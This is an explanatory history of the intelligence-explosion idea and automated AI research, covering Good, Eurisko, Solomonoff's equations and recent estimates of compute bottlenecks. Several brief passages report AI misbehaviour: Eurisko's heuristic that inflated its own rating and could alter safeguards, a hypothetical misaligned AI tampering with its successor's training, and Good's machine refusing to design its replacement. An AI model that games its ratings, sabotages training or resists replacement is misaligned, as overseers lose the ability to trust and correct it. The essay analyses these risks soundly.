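# The scenario of many AI researchers working in parallel: a history from 1951 to 2026

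## The scenario of many AI researchers and what it assumes

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI systems improving AI, that compresses years of progress into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines than people can. Early versions of the idea usually had one machine designing its successor. In most recent versions, a company builds an AI system that can do the job of one of its own researchers, then runs thousands or millions of copies at once to develop the next system.

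The loop starts when an AI system matches a human AI researcher. Such a system is an automated researcher, and because it is software, the company can run as many copies as its chips allow. The copies look for ways to improve AI. Some of their findings let the next system run on less compute, so the same chips can hold more copies. Other findings make the next system more capable, so each copy does better work. Both kinds of finding strengthen the workforce, which then starts the next round.

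Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reduce the scenario to two parts: AI systems expand the research workforce, and the expanded workforce builds better AI systems. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, a sign of how mainstream the scenario has become. They concentrate on what researchers call a software intelligence explosion, in which all the progress comes from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. A company can use improved software in its research almost immediately, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

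Chan and colleagues estimate how large the workforce could be from tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces as it works. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, whereas leading AI companies employ thousands. They assume that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems, and they count all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, much of which presumably serves customers.

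Part of the loop already operates. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the company's research organization. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

### What AI researchers do all day

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a standard American catalogue of jobs, divides AI research into more than sixty tasks. The tasks fall into six groups, which OpenAI labels decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

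Suppose a researcher suspects that a change in how a model learns would give the same results with less computing. She writes the code, then trains one small model with the change and one without. If the gain looks real, she tries again at a larger size, because some tricks that help a small model do little for a big one. If the change still helps, it goes into the training run for the company's next main model, along with all the other changes that passed their tests.

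| Step | Thinking | Computing power | Elapsed time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing an idea | Nearly all of it | Little | Shrinks if the researcher thinks faster |
| Writing and debugging code | Most of it | Some, for tests | Mostly shrinks too |
| Running an experiment | Some, to watch for faults | A lot | As long as the run takes |
| Interpreting the result | Nearly all of it | Little | Shrinks if the researcher thinks faster |
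| Final training run | Some, to watch for faults | A very large amount | Around three months |

The three-month figure comes from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), which treats those three months as the main delay in the software loop. Improving a model after its main training takes much less time.

The time researchers spend on a step is a poor guide to how much it matters. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*. They described high-level planning as a small part of their time but crucial to a project's success, while coding, debugging and watching training runs took up most of their time. An AI system that took over these time-consuming tasks might therefore speed up research by much more, or much less, than the hours saved would suggest.

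*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, describes writing code and running experiments as work that now takes almost no human time but still requires computing power.

### Three uses of computing power

Discussions of "compute", the usual shorthand for computing power, often run together three things that a lab does with its chips.

Researchers use experimental compute to test whether an idea works. Training compute produces the final model that the lab releases. Inference compute runs models that have finished training, and in this scenario it determines how many automated researchers can work at once. A lab with too little inference compute has too few researchers. If it lacks experimental compute, it may have plenty of researchers but a long queue for the chips. If it lacks training compute, it finds good ideas faster than it can build them into a new model.

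Public figures on the split are patchy, but they all show final training as the smaller part of research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, 9.6% of it on final training runs. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual calculations than of the spending, because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

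There is almost no evidence on how much compute the automated researchers themselves use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available evidence on each input to AI research and found no public data on how much inference compute labs devote to it. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts that a leading company in 2027 will use only 5–10% of its compute to run its AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and another 20% to generate artificial training data. If this is roughly right, the experiments will use several times as much compute as the researchers.

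All these uses compete for the same chips. A company can run more AI researchers by taking chips away from experiments, but then more researchers share fewer experiments. More efficient software helps, because if a model needs half the computing to run, the company can run twice as many copies on the same hardware. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all the research, efficiency gains even at today's pace would make the workforce 100 times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

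### Is progress proportional to thinking?

The classic versions of the scenario assume that AI progress is limited by cognitive labour, meaning the thinking that people or machines put into research. If progress is proportional to this labour, doubling the number of researchers or their speed makes AI improve twice as fast.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a clear modern argument of this kind, though it does not claim strict proportionality. Its premises are that research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year and that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. It concludes that once the AI total starts to rival the human total, research effort will grow much faster, and much faster technological progress will follow. The step from research effort to technological progress is disputed. *From AGI to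 ASI* (2026) restricts a similar argument to the cognitive side of research, because artificial researchers "still need to run experiments and collect data".

Treating researchers as interchangeable units also assumes that enough weak researchers can match a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the assumption is wrong, a million mediocre copies might achieve little, and a modest improvement in each copy might matter more than a headcount would show.

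A hypothetical lab illustrates how much depends on the proportionality assumption. The lab has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run 1,000 experiments a week. It then grows to 100,000 researchers, all as good as the originals, but can still run only 1,000 experiments a week.

If thinking is the only limit, the 100,000 researchers make progress up to 100 times faster, and a year's worth of advance takes less than four days. (It is "up to" because some of them will have the same idea at the same time.)

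Suppose instead that each experiment needs one researcher for one week plus a fixed share of the chips, and that extra thinking can't make up for missing chips. The budget still covers 1,000 experiments a week, so 99,000 researchers have nothing to run and progress does not change.

Real research very likely falls in between, because the 99,000 would find something useful to do. They could argue about which experiments should get the chips, catch bugs before a faulty run wastes a week, or look for small trials that predict the results of large ones. Research taste, the skill of picking experiments and ideas worth pursuing, becomes more valuable when trials are scarce. All this gets more out of each experiment, but nobody knows how much.

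The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and attempts to estimate it for AI labs have been inconclusive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports opposite results from two models. In the baseline model, thinking substitutes well for compute. In the model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two are such strong complements that extra thinking alone might not be enough to produce explosive progress. The data were limited, and the result depended on how experiments were described in the model.

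Informed guesses suggest that progress would speed up enormously, but by far less than the increase in labour. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered a company that replaces each employee with 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times faster than a human, which is 900 times as much cognitive labour. They expected a shortage of compute for experiments and guessed, with a great deal of uncertainty, that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a workforce 50 times larger and 50 times faster, made up entirely of world-class researchers, and gives a best guess of about 20 times faster progress.

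### Four frictions

Most of the disagreement about the scenario comes down to how strongly four things hold progress back:

- Ideas get harder to find, because researchers make the easy improvements first, such as removing duplicate text from training data, and each later gain takes more effort.
- Experimental compute is limited, so a lab can run only so many trials however many researchers it has.
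- Parallel work has limits, because extra researchers duplicate one another or have to wait for a result that someone else is still producing.
- Some steps take a fixed time, and a training run that needs three months needs them whether ten researchers are waiting for it or ten million.

Chan and colleagues add a possible shortage of training data, and tasks that resist automation for longer than the rest.

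When research steps must happen in order, adding more copies of an AI researcher helps little, but one that thinks 50 times faster finishes the thinking between steps in a fiftieth of the time. Neither more copies nor faster thinking shortens a training run already under way. More efficient training software might shorten the next run by reaching the same level of ability with less computing, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

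### Why the pace matters for risk

The speed of the loop determines how much warning people would get of dangerous abilities and how much time they would have to check what AI systems are doing. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. Safety testing, legislation and international negotiation are mostly limited by how fast people can work, and a government that needed a year to respond would be behind by what now counts as ten years of progress.

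*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for automated research by whether it compresses two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, said that it is "most important to go slowly and cautiously" during the period when the most extreme risks emerge. An intelligence explosion would mean going through that period very quickly.

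Oversight could also get worse as the work speeds up. Chan and colleagues expect people who take less part in research to lose the chance to spot problems and the expertise to fix them. An AI system with goals its developers did not intend might then tamper with the training of its successor, and fewer people would be able to notice. Anthropic has already found human review of code to be a bottleneck because its AI systems write so much of it. Such a bottleneck puts pressure on a company to review less.

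One hopeful reply is that automated researchers can work on safety too, which OpenAI gives as one of its reasons for building them. This is a fair point for work that happens entirely on computers, such as finding and repairing software flaws, but it is weaker where protection depends on the physical world. Chan and colleagues argue, for example, that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but that a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time.

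Which friction dominates also affects what outsiders could see and do. If a shortage of chips for experiments limits progress, governments could roughly track it by watching data centres and slow it by restricting them. If thinking is the limit, a company could speed up sharply on hardware it already owns. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so the acceleration might be well under way before outsiders knew about it.

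## From Turing to Solomonoff, 1951–1985: machines that design better machines

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester. He predicted that once people had begun to build thinking machines, the machines would soon overtake human abilities. He argued that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He did not suggest that they would design their own successors.

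I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, imagined a machine designing a better one in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). In his scenario, engineers first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They then build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They educate the baby Newton, teach it how it works, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good expected science to develop explosively at that point, with giant strides every month on problems such as those in medicine.

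He also thought it would be economical to let his machines communicate so closely that they acted as a single machine. Whether they counted as one machine or several would then be a matter of definition. This close communication would give them an advantage over human committees, whose members have only speech, which is slow.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

The version that people usually quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes up only a few sentences of a long paper, most of which is about memory, meaning and the brain. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

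1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

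The third step needs an assumption that Good leaves unstated, which is that people designed the first machine. Without it, a machine might surpass every human designer and still be unable to design something better than itself. If people did design the machine, a better designer than they are should be able to improve on their work. The same reasoning applies to the second machine, as long as it is a better designer than the first.

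These steps don't determine how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Suppose each new machine gains half as much ability as the one before it gained. Every machine is still better than the last, as the argument requires, but the total gain never exceeds twice the first one. An explosion requires gains to stay large from one generation to the next and generations to follow each other quickly.

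The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If designing a machine is purely intellectual work, a better thinker is enough to produce a better machine. But engineers have to build a machine to find out whether its design works, and they often learn from that trial what the next design should be.

Elsewhere in the paper, Good wrote that choosing the right parameters for the first ultraintelligent machine, and even the right philosophy of design, would depend on successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment". He thought nobody would have the machine on the drawing board until many people had "talked big" and others had "built small". He also expected the experiments needed to test his theory of the brain to be laborious and expensive. But he did not apply any of this to the machines that the first ultraintelligent machine would design.

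He did discuss the cost of building the first one, estimating that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. To judge whether that was worth paying, he borrowed an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much. He doubted that anyone would put up more than £100 million, a thousandth of Keynes's estimated worth, and thought even this might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

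Good also guessed that once engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the expense would probably make it ultraintelligent. He offered no evidence that extra hardware would add that much ability. If the expense had to rise a thousandfold instead, the first ultraintelligent machine might come long after the first human-level one.

He mentions equipment again when he considers a machine that refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job. He answers that such a machine could gradually improve itself beyond recognition "by acquiring new equipment". Somebody would have to manufacture and install that equipment, so even this kind of improvement would take more than thought.

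The paper often refers to parallel working inside a single machine, which a modern reader can mistake for many machines working in parallel. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be "ultraparallel", meaning that millions of its components would operate at the same time, as neurons do. In the explosion argument he refers to machines in the plural, but there one machine designs better ones, and the argument does not depend on many machines sharing the research.

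Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In his 1965 paper he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Some of his technical guesses were much more accurate. He expected success to come from a very large artificial neural network that learned partly by positive and negative reinforcement and had great facility with ordinary language.

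Readers had raised objections before the 1965 paper appeared. An editor of the volume that contained Good's 1962 essay added a note at the end, suggesting that some scientific problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. In a footnote to the same essay, Good passed on R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments with artificial neural networks might mislead if the networks were too small. AI researchers today have the same worry about trials on small models.

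### Eurisko and the trouble with self-improvement

Good's argument assumes a machine that already surpasses everyone. In the following decades, a few programmers tried to get much weaker programs to improve themselves. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon failed to get their General Problem Solver, one of the earliest AI programs, to improve its own methods. The best-known attempt after that was Eurisko, which the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976.

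Eurisko grew out of AM, an earlier program of Lenat's that explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb. As AM moved into new areas of mathematics, its old heuristics became less useful, and it could not find powerful new ones. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1983) recalled that it had seemed straightforward to fix this by making heuristics one more subject for the program to explore. A typical heuristic in Eurisko was to try generalising an operation that had worked many times.

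*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program of the same name that stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so its rules could operate on other rules. The program picked a task, applied whichever rules seemed relevant, and recorded how useful the results were. It then raised the rated worth of rules that led to good results and lowered the worth of those that wasted time.

Lenat tried the program in eight fields. Its most famous success came in a war game in which each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. Eurisko then designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. This took 1,300 hours on a personal computer of the time. Each morning Lenat went through the overnight results, removing rules he thought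 were bad and rewarding those he liked. The resulting fleet won the national tournament in 1981, and a completely different one won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%.

Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, enough for the ship to fight on as before.

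The program also did well at designing three-dimensional computer chips, where it found a simple device that performed two logical operations at once. It did less well in mathematics, where after about 500 hours it had considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of those were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful rule specific to the mathematics it was studying.

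Eurisko's work on its own rules produced stranger results. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible rating, and Lenat eventually found that it did so by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a promising conjecture. The rules had access to the whole program and could have changed any safeguard he added, so he put a small part of the code where they could not change it. Another rule called for deleting all machine-made heuristics as terrible, and Eurisko chose that rule as one of the first to delete.

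Solomonoff wrote in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that Lenat had been unable to get Eurisko to devise good heuristics for itself. This is a little harsh, since Lenat reported some successes. In one case, Eurisko loosened the conditions under which a rule applied, gained nothing from it, and added a lasting rule against that kind of change. But these were small gains, and attempts to let the program rewrite its own control code always produced bugs. The biggest improvement came from Lenat himself, who spent years breaking long rules into short, standard pieces that the program could alter without ruining them.

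He observed that testing a new rule took roughly ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to judge the rule. So improving its own research method, which would speed up all its other work, also took the most effort to test.

Lenat also concluded that automated discovery works only where a program can carry out experiments or simulate them. The war game met this condition because the computer could simulate a battle in 2 to 30 minutes. Exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, allowed neither. A program that learns from a simulation also cannot go beyond the knowledge that the simulation's makers put into it. Lenat wrote that a program using a simulator built on Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but never Einstein's.

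Eurisko also depended on people to describe each new field. According to LessWrong's entry on the program, this led Lenat to start Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense facts and concepts.

### Solomonoff's seven milestones

Ray Solomonoff had been thinking about general methods of discovery since he was a teenager. Grace Solomonoff recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026) that he took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, and in 1960 invented algorithmic probability, a general theory of prediction. His 1985 paper is an early explicit model of a population of artificial researchers. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) lists Good and Solomonoff together as early defenders of the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving machines will bring a fundamental break in human history. Good relied on a machine cleverer than any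 person, while Solomonoff could start from machines only about as clever as a person.

Solomonoff set out seven milestones, the first of them already past.

| Milestone | What it would be | Solomonoff's timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The Dartmouth meeting, the start of modern AI | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including the kind that people call creative | 1 to 50 years away, much more likely 2 to 25 |
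| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps as little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | The same as C |
| E | A machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it is built for | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
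| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years from the starting point of his equations |

He considered B the critical bottleneck. He thought too few people were working on general theory, because the commercial success of narrow "expert systems" had drawn bright graduate students away.

In Solomonoff's scenario, copying would produce a large workforce between E and F. Training the first very intelligent machine would cost a great deal, but training the second would cost very little, because its owners could transfer the contents of the first one's memory. He estimated that at most several thousand creative people were responsible for progress in computer science, so ten thousand duplicates of a human-level machine would match the entire community. He wanted the machines to work at first mainly on mathematics and science, particularly computer science, to help speed up the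 construction of more machines.

He based his prices on the trend of the time, with the cost of computing halving about every four years. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving would cut this by a factor of about a thousand, to $100 million. That puts the starting point of his equations in 2025, provided somebody had also solved the software problem by then.

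### The equations

The model has two equations and five symbols:

- t is time in years from the starting point.
- c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at t = 0.
- x is the amount of computing power that a dollar buys, with x = 1 at t = 0.
- R is the rate of spending on AI computers. If R = 1 and prices stayed as they were at the start, a year's spending would buy machines equal to the entire human community.
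- A is a constant that links the size of the community to the speed at which computing gets cheaper.

The first equation describes how the community grows:

dc/dt = Rx

In Solomonoff's model, the research community gains as many artificial researchers each year as that year's budget buys. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) points out that the number of human researchers stays the same.

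The second equation describes how computing gets cheaper:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of x, so twice as many researchers make computing power per dollar grow twice as fast. Solomonoff chose A so that the original community, with c = 1, doubles x every four years, which gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. Once the machines equal the human community, c = 2 and the doubling time falls to two years.

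A few lines of algebra combine the two equations. The second is the same as dx/dt = Acx. Multiplying both sides by R gives R(dx/dt) = Ac(Rx), and because Rx equals dc/dt, this becomes

R(dx/dt) = Ac(dc/dt)

Integrating both sides over time gives Rx = Ac²/2 + K, where K is a constant. At the start c and x both equal 1, so K = R − A/2. Putting this value back in, and writing dc/dt for Rx, gives Solomonoff's result:

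dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, a large community that doubles in size grows about four times as fast, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Under ordinary exponential growth, it would grow only twice as fast, and every doubling would take the same time. When the doubling times keep shrinking this way, an endless series of doublings can fit into a limited time, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 2. Under this equation, the community therefore becomes infinitely large on a definite date for any positive R.

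Solomonoff gave the time to this "infinity point" for three rates of spending: 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. These figures are approximate, since integrating his equation directly gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. His main example was R = 0.1, which corresponds to spending $10 million a year when ten thousand machines cost $100 million.

Money matters surprisingly little in these results. A hundred times as much spending brings the infinity point forward by a factor of less than five, because a small budget can simply wait for computing to get cheaper. Most of the growth also comes very late. For R = 0.1 the equation gives these values:

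| Years from the start | Size of the community (c) | Time for computing costs to halve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.1 years |
| 8 | 3.8 | About a year |
| 10 | 11.6 | About 4 months |
| 10.9 | About 120 | About 12 days |

For the first five years an observer would see nothing very dramatic.

### No experiments and no factories

The last row of that table describes an industry that halves the cost of computing every 12 days. Engineers would have to develop a better chip, test it, equip a factory to make it and deliver it within each 12-day period. The equations allow this because none of their five symbols represents a laboratory, a trial or a production line. In the first equation, spending money adds working researchers immediately. In the second, the rate at which computing gets cheaper varies only with the size of the community.

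Solomonoff's model gives mathematical form to Good's second premise, that designing machines is intellectual work. In the model, the improvement of machines is exactly proportional to the number of minds working on it.

A simple variation shows how much depends on the second equation. Suppose that extra researchers cannot speed up hardware at all, because factories and experiments already set the pace. The labour that counts in the second equation then stays at c = 1 however many machines there are, and computing power per dollar goes on doubling every four years. The first equation still applies, so the community still grows, according to

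c = 1 + (R/A)(2^(t/4) − 1)

For R = 0.1, the community is about 4.3 times its starting size after 11 years. Under Solomonoff's equation, its size becomes infinite at about the same time.

If hardware progress rises only with the square root of the community's size, so that four times as many researchers make it twice as fast, the infinity point for R = 0.1 moves from 11 years to about 18. Growth still reaches infinity in a finite time if hardware progress rises with any positive power of the community's size, however small. If it rises only with the logarithm of that size, growth keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity in a finite time, as Sandberg notes for a closely related equation. A firm ceiling on the speed of hardware progress also removes the infinity. A gradual fall in A would only delay it, though a fast enough fall would prevent it. Economists later found that Moore's law,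 the long-running trend in chip improvement, needed ever more researchers to keep it going, which is evidence of such a fall.

Solomonoff's AI researchers multiply because their hardware gets cheaper. They never become cleverer or more efficient, as they would in a software intelligence explosion. Leaving out factories therefore matters more than it would in a model of software.

### Solomonoff's own doubts

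Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations stop being valid near the infinite point. He identified the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing as the critical assumption. That fall had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see several more that would extend it by a few orders of magnitude, but he admitted that beyond those there was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

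Sandberg takes a similar view of such models in general. He thinks an infinite value suggests that some factor outside the model will start to matter before the predicted date, but that the model may still describe earlier growth well. He compares such models to theories of gravity, which physicists use successfully even though the equations produce infinities in extreme conditions.

Solomonoff still thought it "very likely" that the community would grow by a factor of at least 100 in the 11 years, which is how he reached Milestone G. This claim needs almost the same assumptions as growth to infinity. In his equation, the community reaches 100 times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity point, when computing costs are halving every two weeks. If costs could never halve faster than once a year, still four times the rate he started from, the community would be about 17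 times its original size after 11 years.

Solomonoff then asked what a scientific community 100 times as large would do. He asked readers to imagine the previous century's advances, including relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear power, lasers and computers, all arriving in a single year. This again assumes that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, now across all of science and technology. The assumption fits the theories on his list better than the machines. A hundred times as many physicists might well have reached quantum mechanics sooner, but engineers developed large rockets by launching them and finding out what went wrong.

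He thought society would have trouble absorbing so much at once, since it had made poor use of nuclear energy even with decades to consider it. He hoped the machines would explain each new technology in terms people could follow and predict the results of social action, but he was not certain people would use the predictions wisely.

### Two experts in the same head

Solomonoff added two afterthoughts to the paper, with opposite implications. In the first, he said he might have underestimated the cost of hardware equal to a human brain by a factor of 3 to 10. With that cost halving every four years, the starting point would be delayed by about 6 to 13 years.

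The second was that he had probably overestimated, by at least as much, how large a machine it would take to match the computer science community. He reasoned that two scientists working more or less independently produce about twice as much as one, and far more if they communicate very well. But people communicate mainly through speech, a very narrow channel that gives them little access to ideas others have not put into words. All the parts of one large machine could have rapid access to each other "in all conceivable detail". He therefore expected a machine with n times the processing capacity to be much more than n times as productive, and he preferred a pair of experts sharing one head to a pair sharing a room.

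He did not include this in his equations, which would have predicted even faster growth if he had. If doubling the community made hardware progress four times as fast, for instance, the infinity point for R = 0.1 would come after about 7 years.

Most modern estimates of parallel research assume instead that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output. Solomonoff was thinking of a real advantage of machines, fast communication, which Good had noted in 1962 when he compared linked machines with committees. But two researchers who communicate quickly may still need the same experimental result before either can continue. Good had also considered, in a footnote, whether a brain with too many neurons might run into "insuperable problems of organisation", just as businesses and countries can be too large, but he thought there were better explanations for why people are not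 cleverer.

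## Faster minds and the need for experiments, 1986–2008

Solomonoff imagined artificial researchers growing in number while each thought at roughly a human pace. Other writers imagined faster researchers instead. Doubling a researcher's speed, unlike adding a second researcher, doesn't lead to duplicated work or waiting for a colleague, but it makes waiting for experiments a bigger problem. To someone who thinks a million times faster than a person, a one-day test would seem to last 2,700 years.

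### Drexler's engineer in a coffee mug

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) estimated that a machine built like a brain could think about a million times faster than a person. Synapses, the connections between brain cells, respond in thousandths of a second, and experimental electronic switches were already a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. Drexler based his estimate on the smaller of these two ratios.

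He pictured this machine as a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, drawing 15 megawatts and boiling three tons of cooling water a minute. Every ten seconds it would do as much design work as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days. He also considered running many copies, taking up a remark by the AI pioneer John McCarthy that a building could hold ten thousand such minds working together.

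Unlike Solomonoff, Drexler dealt with experiments directly. His book is mainly about nanotechnology, especially assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that would build objects atom by atom. He argued that engineers run so many tests because they handle matter in bulk. Nobody can predict how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends, since tiny cracks weaken it in ways that depend on exactly how it was made. Assemblers would build to exact specifications, so designers could calculate much of what they now have to test. When they did need a test, assemblers could make microscopic apparatus in minutes and run a million ordinary experiments at once. Experiments would therefore slow automated engineers down, "but not so much as one might expect".

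All of this depends on assemblers, which did not exist when Drexler wrote. Somebody would have to develop the first ones in ordinary laboratories, with ordinary delays. He expected design software to shorten that stage, but faster thinking can shorten only part of it. If a project needs six months of thought and six months of tests, an engineer who thinks a million times faster finishes the thinking in 16 seconds, but the tests still take six months.

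He also allowed an exception for cases where "basic knowledge is lacking". That is a large exception for AI research, because Drexler wrote that genuine artificial intelligence would need new science and so could not be firmly projected. He thought many fields would rise quickly to the limits set by natural law and then stop, rather than accelerate endlessly.

### Vinge on thinking as a substitute for testing

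The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did most to popularise the word "singularity" for a runaway of this kind. Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. In *Technological Singularity*, a magazine version of the essay, he wrote that developments people had thought were a million years away would probably arrive in the next century.

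Vinge's main reason was the speed of trial and error. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each change by letting creatures live or die. People can try out actions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. He thought machines that ran such trials far faster would open a gap as large as the one between people and animals.

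Mental trials replace some physical ones, but they are only as good as the knowledge they are based on. Lenat had made the same point about programs that learn from simulations.

Vinge did not think speed alone was enough. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he also considered the possibility that software's effectiveness might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each doubling of hardware would add the same modest amount of effectiveness.

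### Four years to infinity

In November 1996 Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web essay called *Staring into the Singularity* to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky was 17, and later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied out the core of a later version, which reaches its conclusion by rewording one claim twice:

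1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. Computing speed doubles every two years of work.
3. Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work.

The first line is the observed trend. The second is that the trend comes from the work of chip designers. The third measures that work in time as the designers experience it, which makes no difference until the designers are programs running on the chips they improve.

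Suppose that such programs start out at human speed. They take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run twice as fast themselves. The next doubling also takes them two subjective years, but only one year passes outside. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2/(1 − ½) = 4 years

Computing speed therefore becomes infinite four years after the programs match human researchers. Unlike Solomonoff's model, this one produces that result without including a budget or recruits.

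The roboticist Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote down a smooth version. He let computer speed V grow exponentially with the world's knowledge W, so V = exp(W). If people add knowledge at a steady rate, then W = t and V = exp(t), the ordinary exponential trend. If computers do the work instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

dW/dt = V

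Since V = exp(W), this gives dV/dt = V². If V starts at 1, the solution is V = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, or about 2.9 years with Yudkowsky's two-year doubling. This is sooner than four years because these researchers benefit from each improvement at once, without waiting for a full doubling.

Both versions count only the researchers' subjective time, as if manufacturing, deliveries and tests took no time. To see how much this matters, suppose that each two-year doubling consists of 18 months of thinking, which speeds up with the computers, and 6 months of making and testing the chips, which does not.

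| Doubling | If all the time is thinking | If 6 months go on making and testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 24 months | 24 months |
| Second | 12 months | 15 months |
| Third | 6 months | 10.5 months |
| Fourth | 3 months | About 8 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | About 7 months |
| Much later | Almost no time | Just over 6 months |
| Total time for endless doublings | 4 years | No limit |

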